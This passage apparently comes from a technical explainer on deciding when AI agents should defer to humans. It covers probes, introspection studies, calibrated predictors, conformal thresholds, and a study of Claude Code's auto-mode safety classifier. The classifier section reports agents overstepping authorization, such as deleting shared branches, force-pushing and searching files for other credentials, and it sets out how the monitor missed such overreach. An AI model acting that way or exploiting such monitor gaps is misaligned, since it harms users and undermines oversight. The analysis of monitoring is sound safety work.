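| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Word problems in mathematics | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On familiar questions, the outside predictor was slightly better than the probe, so knowing what kinds of question a model gets wrong was enough. On new subjects, the probe did much better, except on word problems, where no method worked. The probe also needed little data, which is an advantage for a company that has few records or whose tasks change often. About 160 questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of nearly 50,000.

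The probe was not necessarily reading private information. The outside predictor had only a summary of the question, while the probe had the activity of a language model that could have answered it. Perhaps any capable model's activity shows that a city is obscure, and most models do poorly on questions about obscure cities.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the fairer comparison in *Masked by Consensus*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B the same questions, then trained probes to predict a model's correctness from either its own internal activity or another model's. On the full test sets, probes using a model's own activity had no consistent advantage. On factual questions, they did better only for Gemma, whose activity also best predicted the other two models' correctness. On mathematics, they did better for none of the three.

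However, models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of these three models had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Signs that Gemma knows an answer are therefore good evidence that Llama knows it too, which could hide any private information a model has about itself. Ashuach and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activity now predicted its success better in all nine comparisons on factual questions, but it still had no advantage on mathematical ones.

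The gain on facts was small. In a version of the analysis that added Qwen-3-32B as a comparison model, it was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC for the three smaller models, averaged over layers. It appeared only in the middle and later layers, which fits the idea that the signal reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem than on the model, so any model that reads the problem can detect it.

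Restricting the test to disagreements also puts the outsider at a disadvantage, because on every one of those questions, any sign in the outsider's activity that it knows the answer is misleading about whether the model does. The result is still decent evidence that private information about facts exists. But the full test sets are a better guide to how much that information would help on a company's ordinary mix of cases, and on those sets it hardly helps at all.

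### Introspection experiments

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can report on themselves. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers without writing the answers out, such as whether its next number in a sequence would be odd or even. They then trained a second model to predict the same features of the first model's answers, using the same facts about the first model. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

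Binder and colleagues also trained a model further to change its behaviour, without telling it anything about the change. Its predictions about itself shifted to match the new behaviour, which is hard to explain if it had only memorized a description of itself.

This is the best-known evidence for private information, but it is of limited use for deferral. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may work out its answer internally and then read off the feature it was asked to predict. That would let it predict its answer without showing whether the answer is right. For example, a model about to give a wrong birth year could still correctly predict the last digit of the year it will give. The models also failed to predict their own behavior on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story, and an agent's work is usually longer than that.

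*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) objects that a model may predict itself well only because no other model is as similar to it. The study tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability and also asked the model which was better English. If a model can introspect, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. The study found no such advantage. The more similar two models were, the better one's replies predicted the other's probabilities, and being the same model added nothing beyond that similarity.

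Llama and GPT-4o are not nearly identical, so the differences between them could explain some or all of the 17 points. But Song and colleagues didn't train their models to predict themselves, so their result doesn't directly refute Binder and colleagues'. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that models predict themselves better than they predict others because they have access to their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't show they are aware of their own processing.

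Later results are just as mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations from other models did, even stronger ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other learned to predict its own. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), success at explaining a model's behaviour depended at least as much on the explainer's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

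In another experiment, Lindsey added the pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as writing in capitals, to a Claude model while it handled an unrelated query. When Lindsey asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model named the concept in some trials. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that describes this experiment, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

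Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without anyone directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported tampering here too. They seemed to detect something odd without being able to identify its source. Singh and colleagues conclude that this falls short of introspection, which seems right. But deferral doesn't require introspection in their sense. Even a crude detector of unusual states would help an agent decide when to defer if such states tended to come before mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

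### Inside information in an outside rule

Even if private information exists, it need not favour self-assessment, because a probe is an outside rule that can use it too. It would favour self-assessment only if the model's own report reflected more of it than a probe could detect. In the experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, the probe beat stated confidence on average on every set of questions, although Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than the probe on simple sums, at 0.91 against 0.84.

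*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found a similar gap on questions with false premises, which a model should challenge instead of answering. Wagner gave five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of them with false premises. The table shows the range of AUROCs for telling the two kinds apart.

| Source of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.49–0.58 |
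| Model's estimate that it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Model's verdict on the premise | 0.43–0.67 |
| Classifier that sees only the question's words | 0.59 |
| Probe, by difference of averages | 0.74–0.78 |

Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound revealed only part of the relevant information in their internal activity. When Wagner told a model to check premises before answering, it challenged sound premises as well as false ones. Giving that instruction only when the probe flagged a problem tripled the proportion of challenges that were justified.

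The probe outperformed the models' own reports, but that doesn't mean its signal is private to those models, since another model's activity might reveal the same false premises. A probe can also easily look better than it is. In Wagner's results on an older set of unanswerable questions, probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that saw only the words of the questions got 0.87, so an outsider could have learned most of the signal without any model's activity.

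Probes have also done well at predicting whether agents succeed at tasks. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested three small coding models that had up to ten turns to complete a task in a command line, a database or Python. One probe averaged the model's activity at the end of each command and predicted success with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Calibrated output probabilities scored 0.45 to 0.70, and a method that tracked how those probabilities changed over the run scored 0.58 to 0.80. In all nine combinations of model and task, the best score came from the averaging probe or from another probe that tracked how the activity changed from step to step.

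An agent's probe can score well by recognizing difficult tasks, without detecting anything about how the current attempt is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure, and every attempt at the second a 90% chance, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. Because it uses no information from the attempts themselves, it can't distinguish successes from failures within either task.

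To separate the two skills, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used records of two open models that had each tried the same 500 programming tasks ten times. They trained probes on the models' internal activity after one, three, five and ten turns, then tested how well the probes distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task. The average AUROC was 0.51 for both models, barely better than chance. For one model, they had enough data to rule out a true value of about 0.55 or more. Features of the visible record, such as message lengths and error messages, were also poor predictors early on, but reached an AUROC of 0.66 once the attempt was complete.

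This removes much of the private information that agents' probes appeared to contain, at least early in a task. Outsiders can learn most of the difficulty that remains. The two models' success rates on the 500 tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so someone who knew only how often one model solved each task could predict fairly well which tasks the other would fail.

Public difficulty may be all that a refund department needs, because each request is new and the department wants to know which requests the agent is likely to get wrong, not which of ten attempts at the same request will go best. When a coding agent is about to delete a database, the task may be easy, but this particular attempt may have gone wrong, perhaps because the agent guessed at something it should have checked. Early probes are little help in detecting such errors, though a deletion often comes late in a task, when the record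 contains more evidence.

A company can use a probe only if it can read the model's internal activity, which it usually can't do with a closed model it rents. An outside rule can then get the model's private information only from what the model writes and, if the developer provides them, its output probabilities. If the company records the agent's confidence with every action, it can fit the predictor with and without that confidence to see how much the agent knows that isn't in the other records.

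## How is a separate predictor built and set to decide?

Suppose a company's support agent handles refund requests. For each one, it proposes to pay some amount or to refuse, and the company wants a predictor to decide which proposals take effect at once and which go to a clerk. During a trial, clerks checked all 3,000 of the agent's proposals before the company acted on them, and 88% were right. A wrong decision costs the company 20 times as much as a review.

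### Defining success

The company first has to define a correct refund decision, and the easiest signals to use are poor ones. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was confident in a grocery order because every call to the shop's software had returned success. The order had still failed, because the agent left out the delivery slot and the date defaulted to that day. Similarly, a refund payment can go through to someone who wasn't owed it, and overpaid customers seldom complain. A better definition of a correct decision is one that a senior clerk would have made after seeing the full file a month later.

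For longer tasks, the definition should refer to the final result. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that a long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step was correct. Hathidara therefore labels every step with the outcome of the whole attempt.

A language model could judge the outcomes more cheaply than a senior clerk. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) labelled agents' runs this way, and its judge agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time. That agreement is good enough for comparing methods, but a company with a threshold of 0.95 is trying to measure an error rate of about 5%, and the judge may be wrong at least that often.

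Some requests have no right answer for the agent to find. If a customer wants a refund for "the broken one" from an order of six items, the file doesn't show which item broke. The company should record such cases separately from ordinary mistakes, because a score that detects one kind of failure may miss the other.

### Keeping the records

Each record should contain the facts available just before payment, the agent's proposal and its stated confidence. The company adds the outcome later, but the predictor's inputs include only what the company knew before payment.

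The timing matters because an agent's outcome becomes easier to predict as its run goes on. Hathidara tested a small model on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. A predictor that used only the number of steps the agent had taken and how much it had written had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.86, and did better than the model's own trained confidence in two of the three settings. Successful runs tend to be shorter, so reaching a late step already makes failure more likely. A predictor tested on steps from whole runs can therefore score well mostly because it has learned that long runs tend to fail, which doesn't help early in a run.

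The company also has to divide its records, here using 1,500 to fit the rule, 500 to recalibrate it and 1,000 to set the threshold. Reusing the same cases for all three would make the rule look better than it is, as happened in the early studies that tested equations on the people used to fit them.

### Fitting the score

The usual tool is logistic regression, in which the weighted inputs add up to the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). For the refund agent, the fitted rule might be

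log-odds = 2.5 − 0.3 × (amount in hundreds of dollars) − 0.5 × (earlier refunds) − 0.4 × (retries) + 0.4 × (log-odds of the agent's stated confidence).

Software chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. For a $50 refund to a customer with no earlier refunds, where the agent needed no retries and says it is 97% sure, the log-odds are 3.74, a probability of 0.98. For a $200 refund with one earlier refund, one retry and the same stated confidence, the probability is 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, the first refund goes ahead and the second goes to a clerk.

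Zhang, Xiong and Wu built a rule of this kind for agents that answer questions using tools. Its 48 inputs all came from the probabilities the model gave the words it wrote during a run. The inputs included how those probabilities changed from step to step, how much they varied within a step and how long the run was. A penalty on large weights removed the inputs that contributed little. The table compares the rule with the agents' stated confidence on three sets of questions.

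| Questions | AUROC, stated | AUROC, rule | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Very hard expert questions (HLE) | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 |

On the hardest questions, the rule removed almost all of the overconfidence but hardly improved the ranking. It would stop an agent from acting on answers that are probably wrong but would identify few that are safe to release.

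A fine-tuned language model can replace the regression. It can read the customer's message, which a regression can use only after someone turns it into numbers. But it needs more data. Xiao and colleagues trained theirs on about 10,000 marked answers from each model. In Zhang, Xiong and Wu's tests with 100 to 400 runs, regression had a lower average error than neural networks and other flexible methods, and its results varied much less. The refund company has 1,500 records, about 180 of them mistakes, so it should probably start with regression.

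### What the agent's confidence adds

The refund rule uses the agent's stated confidence as one more input, as a scoring tool might use a surgeon's impression. If the agent said 80% instead of 97% about the $50 refund, the estimate would fall from 0.98 to just under 0.95, and the refund would go to a clerk.

The measured benefit of adding stated confidence varies widely. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) combined stated confidence with a score computed from the models' reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, adding Claude's stated confidence raised the AUROC by 0.112. On GPQA, adding Claude's raised it by only 0.006, and on medical questions, adding Gemini's raised it by 0.002. Gemini's stated confidence was a good signal by itself, with an AUROC of 0.751, but it mostly repeated what the other score already contained. Claude's stated confidence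 was much steadier on MMLU-Pro than on GPQA when the researchers asked for it repeatedly. A company could run the same check on its own agent before relying on the agent's stated confidence.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence partly overlaps with its output probabilities, so stated confidence probably adds less to a rule that already has those probabilities. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) used logistic regression to combine several scores taken from models' outputs and found only marginal gains in AUROC. Facts from outside the model, such as a customer's earlier refunds, are less likely to overlap with its confidence.

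Zhang, Zhu and colleagues use stated confidence without a regression. Their method finds the 50 past cases most similar to the new one in both task and stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. If the agent states 90% confidence but only 30 of those 50 cases succeeded, the estimate is 60%. The method then shows the model those cases, asks it to revise its confidence, and averages the revised figure with the success rate, so the model's judgement still makes up half of the final estimate.

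The tests of the method covered nine benchmarks and four models. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the method ranked answers at least as well as asking the model ten times and measuring agreement, with about a tenth of the compute. On agent tasks, abstaining on the 10% of cases with the lowest confidence raised the success rate among the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points.

### Recalibrating

A fitted rule can still give overconfident estimates on new cases, so the company checks its calibration on the 500 records set aside for this. If the estimates are off, the company can correct them with one of three standard methods.

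Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number. Dividing by 2 turns 0.97 into 0.85 and 0.90 into 0.75 but leaves 0.50 unchanged. Platt scaling fits a slope and an intercept, so it can also shift every estimate up or down. Isotonic regression assumes only that the success rate never falls as the score rises. It sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups that break this rule. If 94% of the cases scored 0.91 were right but only 90% of an equal number scored 0.93, both groups get 0.92.

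Temperature scaling is too weak for an agent that usually fails. On the very hard questions, it reduced the calibration error of a score based on output probabilities only from 0.69 to 0.44, compared with 0.03 for the fitted rule. This is probably because it can lower high estimates towards 50% but never below, and the agents succeeded much less often than that. Isotonic regression is the most flexible of the three methods, but it can fit chance patterns in a small sample. With 500 records and about 60 mistakes, Platt scaling is the safer choice.

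Recalibration doesn't fix a score that ranks cases badly. In one test by Mammen and colleagues, calibrated output probabilities had a calibration error of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.52, while the probe had a calibration error of 0.040 and an AUROC of 0.78.

### Setting the threshold when clerks make mistakes

The threshold of 0.95 assumes that clerks never make mistakes. But clerks do make mistakes, and more on some requests than on others. Let h be the chance that a clerk would get a particular request right. Deferring then costs c_r + (1 − h) × c_w, and the agent should go ahead if

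p ≥ h − c_r/c_w.

Suppose clerks are right 99% of the time about damaged goods but 85% of the time about partly used subscriptions. The thresholds are then 0.94 for damaged goods and 0.80 for subscriptions. A proposal with an estimate of 0.88 should go to a clerk if it concerns damaged goods and take effect at once if it concerns a subscription.

Researchers call this approach learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced it in *Predict Responsibly* with the example of a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on unpigmented tumours. An ordinary reject option would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should make the prediction itself. They prove that the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for each rejection, is the special case of learning to defer in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case.

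Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the model that makes predictions together with the rule that decides when to defer. If reviews cost nothing, the best rule is to defer whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained alone has to fit both groups and does badly on both. Trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialize in the smaller one. A company that rents a closed model can't retrain it this way, but it can still fit a second predictor for h.

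That second predictor needs records of clerks' decisions and whether those decisions were right, so someone has to recheck a sample. There may be too few records to model each clerk separately. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) instead trains one model for the whole team, with the reviewer's identity as an input. This method needs only one person's decision on each case.

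Learning to defer works less well when the person has information the system lacks. A clerk may do far better than the agent on certain requests by phoning the customer, but if nothing in the file shows which requests those are, the rule can't send them to the clerk. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the deferral rule has to be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases where the person or the agent does better, and that this is impossible when the person relies on information the system can't observe. The company can then use only the clerks' average accuracy on each recorded type of request.

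### Conformal abstention

A threshold set from costs works only if the estimates are accurate. Conformal methods instead choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set limit, even if the score is poor. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues applied these methods to question answering in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), using a score based on how many of a model's repeated answers agreed. For refunds, the score can be the fitted estimate, and the procedure has four steps.

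1. Take n past requests with known outcomes, here the 1,000 held back, and compute the score of each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable share of requests that end in a wrong automatic decision, α, here 2%.
3. For each possible threshold, count the proposals that would have gone ahead and been wrong. Call this number k.
4. Use the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 requests, k can be at most 19, so the company can lower the threshold until just before it would release a 20th wrong decision. The numerator includes an extra 1 in case the decision on the next request is also wrong.

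Under this guarantee, the next request has at most a 2% chance of ending in a wrong automatic decision. The guarantee holds for any score, because a bad score only makes the agent defer more often. But it requires the new request and the 1,000 old ones to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. Requests from a new market would break that assumption. Kotte found that a conformal threshold missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another.

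The 2% is a share of all requests, including those that go to clerks. If the agent decides 640 of 1,000 requests itself and gets 19 wrong, its selective risk is about 3%. If it decides only 300 and gets 19 wrong, its selective risk is over 6%, but the guarantee still holds. The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, so a company with an unlucky set may do worse than 2%.

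Controlling selective risk itself is harder, because lowering the threshold can raise or reduce it. Suppose 6 of the top 100 proposals are wrong, then 6 of the top 120, then 9 of the top 130. The error rate goes from 6% to 5% to 7%. A company looking for the lowest threshold that meets a 5% target would choose the one that accepts the top 120, but the dip there may be luck. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample in which an earlier method that searches this way exceeds its target. The paper's own method starts from a threshold found to be safe on separate data and lowers it by only a limited amount.

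Kotte uses a simpler procedure. It starts at the strictest threshold and moves down, each time calculating an upper confidence limit for the error rate among the released cases. It stops the first time that limit exceeds the target. Kotte's tests used a 90% confidence level, so a certified threshold had at most a 10% chance of exceeding the target error rate on similar cases.

Kotte also calculates that any such method must defer on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases, where μ is the agent's overall error rate and α is the target. For the refund agent, with an error rate of 12% and a target of 5%, the minimum is 7.4%, and only a score that ranked every mistake below every correct decision would achieve it. In practice the deferral rate is much higher. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and at strict targets the best method could certify a threshold in only 80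 of them.

For refunds, the company should probably use the cost-based thresholds and then check the resulting error rate with an upper confidence limit. The costs determine which cases are worth reviewing, and the check protects against estimates that are too high.

### How many cases a guarantee needs

The company needs about 59 decisions in a row without a mistake to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. These must all be cases above the threshold with verified outcomes. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be 0.95^58, or 5.1%, in 58 cases and 4.8% in 59.

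A good rule will often fail such a short test. A rule with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of making 59 right decisions in a row. A longer test can allow some mistakes. At most 4 mistakes in 181 cases supports the same conclusion, and a rule with a 2% error rate passes that test about 70% of the time.

A threshold can pass a test without errors by luck. Wagner checked one on 77 questions with false premises, and Llama-3.1-8B answered none of them, which puts the 95% upper limit on its answer rate for such questions at 3.8%. On another 91 such questions, it answered 7, or 7.7%. That was within the 15% that Wagner allowed, but about twice the limit from the first sample.

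### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

Wagner also tested whether one confidence score can catch both ordinary mistakes and answers to unanswerable questions. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, classifiers fitted to output probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.84, but separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.67. A threshold strict enough to block answers to most unanswerable questions would therefore also block many right answers.

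Wagner's alternative uses two thresholds. The model answers only if a probe indicates the question is answerable and its confidence in the answer is high enough. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions and checked them against two limits on another. The model could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of its wrong answers. The table shows the share of right answers that each policy released on a third set.

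| Policy | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.31 | failed the check |
| Answerability only | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Two thresholds | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| One fitted score combining both | 0.81 | failed the check |

Using both signals clearly helped Llama, but the comparison between the last two rows means little. The third set contained only 16 right answers from Llama, so the difference between 0.75 and 0.81 comes from a single question. The two-threshold policy failed the check on all three smaller models. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the policy passed 68 times for Llama and 18 times for the smallest model.

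The limit on wrong answers was also very loose. Llama was right on only 42% of the answerable questions, so if it released 75% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, almost half of the released answers to those questions would be wrong. Wagner tried stricter limits, but none passed the check for any model, partly because each check included only about 20 wrong answers.

Two thresholds still have a practical advantage for refunds, because the two kinds of failure need different responses. If the agent has probably miscalculated an amount, a clerk should check it. If the file doesn't show which of six items broke, the agent should ask the customer.

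### Missing outcomes and random audits

Once the predictor is in use, the company stops seeing some of the outcomes it needs, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a lender that must make a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Likewise, when an agent defers, the company learns what the clerk did but not what would have happened if the agent had gone ahead.

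The gap can make an outdated rule permanent. If the predictor defers on every refund above $500, the company gets no new evidence about how the agent handles them, even if a better model would get nearly all of them right. A common correction for unrepresentative data is to give more weight to the rarest observed cases, but this can't help if none were observed. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections often fail on this problem, even when the records include everything that influenced the decisions. Where experts consistently make the same decision, they suggest using that decision to fill in the missing outcome. This is reasonable for refunds that every clerk would refuse, but it also copies any mistake that all the clerks share.

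An easier solution works for refunds. The agent can record its proposal before each deferral, and the company can compare it with the decision of a clerk who hasn't seen the proposal. This doesn't work for a coding agent that stops halfway through a task, because it has no finished result to compare.

In such cases the company can let the agent go ahead on a few cases chosen at random. Suppose it does this for 1 in 20 cases just below the threshold, where the estimate is 0.90. If a mistake is as bad as 20 reviews, each of these cases has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2 reviews, one more than if the agent had deferred. When the company refits the rule, it counts each of these cases 20 times to represent the ones it deferred. Random exceptions like these are acceptable for small refunds but not for deleting databases. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) studies a similar idea in recruitment, where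 an algorithm selects some applicants for interview partly to learn about them.

Outcomes are also missing for the decisions the agent makes alone, because nobody looks at them unless a customer complains. A senior clerk should therefore check a random sample. If the clerk checks 200 of 10,000 automatic decisions and finds 6 mistakes, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 6%. The sample has to be random because checking only complaints would miss the overpayments.

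An overall error rate can also hide a group of requests that the agent handles badly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) warns of this problem with any single threshold chosen to control that rate. Suppose the agent gets 9 of 900 domestic refunds wrong and 20 of 100 overseas ones. Its overall error rate is 2.9%, but its error rate on overseas refunds is 20%. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 overseas refunds, so the company should sample those more heavily and, if the errors persist, give them a stricter threshold.

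## What happens when separate classifiers gate working agents?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). After approving enough requests, people stop looking closely at them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

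In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks the agent's consequential actions so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) cites similar modes in OpenAI's Codex and in Qwen Code.

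### How auto mode decides

Fixed rules allow many actions without running the classifier. The agent can read and search files, and it can edit files in the project folder because the user can review those edits later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. At launch, the classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model given a prompt with more than 20 default rules about what to block. The prompt also explains how to tell what the user has authorized. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

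In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on the code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, the agent ran into a login error and began searching files for other credentials. The PocketOS agent also went wrong after a credential problem, but it was running in Cursor, so auto mode wasn't involved.

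The classifier decides in up to two steps. First it answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it would block the action, it processes the same information again, reasoning step by step before giving a final verdict.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives a reason, and the agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the program stops. A single block therefore prevents one action, but the agent still decides whether to defer unless it has reached one of those limits.

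### What the classifier missed

Anthropic tested the classifier on two sets of real actions from its employees' sessions. One contained 10,000 ordinary actions, and the other contained 52 cases of overreach, in which the agent tried to do more than the user had authorized. Employees had refused the 52 overreaching actions at the time, or someone had flagged them later.

| Check | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
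|---|---|---|
| First step only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% |

Over 10,000 actions, the second step reduced needless blocks from about 850 to 40, but it also let more overreach through. How much more depends on how common overreach is. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, the second step lets through roughly one more overreaching action. That is worthwhile unless the extra action does more harm than about 800 needless blocks, each of which usually requires only one retry. Most coding errors do less harm than that, but deleting a live database does more.

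The 17% is also uncertain. It is about nine of the 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The true figure could be towards the upper end, because Anthropic tuned the classifier's first step on the same 52 cases. Some of the early studies in Meehl's book had the same fault. The 52 cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might have treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Asking users to state what they authorize may work better, since *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission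 checking in coding agents* reports an improvement from doing so.

A high number of blocks isn't good evidence that the classifier is useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if the classifier needlessly blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, then about 10% of sessions with 26 such actions will include a block even if the agent never overreaches. Someone would have to check the blocked actions to find out how many were dangerous.

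In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off approval altogether, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Claude Code also applies some fixed rules regardless of the classifier's decision. By default, for example, it does not automatically approve a command in any mode if it recognizes that the command would delete a critical folder.

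### How well do people review the same commands?

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison with human approvers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about what they approved. Approving the dangerous command did not run it, because only the text on the screen had changed.

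The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of them stopped a command, so we can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a tester review every command as well would have caught only six more. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed.

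The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Some of the decline may reflect differences between testers with short sessions and those with long ones, since Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the timing of the planted command at random. Fatigue within a session can't be the main problem, because the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start. They may have become used to approving everything in their own work before the test.

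These figures affect the deferral threshold. A threshold of 0.95 assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. If the reviewer catches only 17% of mistakes, deferring is worthwhile only when the agent's chance of being wrong is above 0.05/0.17, or about 29%. If the reviewer catches 5%, deferring breaks even only when the agent is certain to be wrong.

Asking less often may make each review more useful. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People may pay more attention to plans, although they may also reject a plan because they want something different. If attention is the reason, a gate that sends a person one request a day could get much better reviews than one that sends 50 an hour.

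The study has several weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results in the article that announced auto mode as the default. The testers weren't protecting their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Anthropic also planted "clearly dangerous" commands, while real overreach is often ambiguous. Still, the classifier's 89% catch rate is consistent with the March test, in which it caught about 83% of real overreach (confidence interval about 70% to 91%).

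The study also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped, and a gate that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Figures from elsewhere allow a rough comparison. For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of dangerous commands stopped and the share of harmless ones allowed. If the testers reject 3% of harmless requests, as Claude Code's users do overall, their AUROC is about 0.55, only slightly better than chance. If the classifier blocks 0.4%, its AUROC is about 0.94. Errors in the borrowed figures are unlikely to reverse so large a gap.

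Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

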